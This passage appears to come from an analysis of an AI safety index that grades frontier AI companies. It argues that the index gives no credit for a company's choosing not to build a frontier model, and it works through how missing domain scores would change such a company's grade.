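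No one can calculate how much any of this contributes to a grade, because the reviewers chose their own weights within each domain. The grading also has no specific place for an actual delay. The evidence for the July edition ends on 3 June, so Anthropic's postponement of its next training run in November could not have affected its grade. In a later edition, a reviewer could credit the delay as part of the company's strategy or just as reasonably ignore it.

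A company that builds no frontier models would not normally receive a grade. The Index selects companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that did so before and still invest in building new ones, and it includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute made its selection in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition "in recognition of its sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". A company that stopped building frontier models out of caution would no longer make that investment, so it would eventually drop off the list.

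If reviewers graded such a company anyway, its overall grade would depend on how they treated missing results. The risk assessment domain covers tests of a company's current flagship model, and the current harms domain relies heavily on how models perform in safety tests, so a company with no model would have nothing to show in either. Suppose it earned a B, or 3.0, in each of the other four domains, for its research, governance, openness and written policy. If reviewers gave it an F in the two missing domains, it would average 2.0, a C, which would put it below Anthropic and OpenAI. If they left those domains out of the average, it would have a B and rank first.

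The institute has good reason not to grade companies without frontier models, because its Index is meant to assess how responsibly the leading companies develop and deploy their systems. The institute has also campaigned for a pause and a prohibition, so the Index's scope is not evidence that it holds the narrow definition. But a company can raise its grade by testing its next model more thoroughly, and has no comparable way to raise it by deciding not to build that model.

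Adding an indicator for abstention would be complicated because the index would have to limit the credit to organisations that could have built a dangerous model and chose not to, at least partly because of the danger. Otherwise, any organisation that doesn't build frontier models, such as a bakery, would get credit for AI safety. The index would need evidence of both the ability and the motive, such as a cancelled order for chips and a record of the decision from before the announcement.
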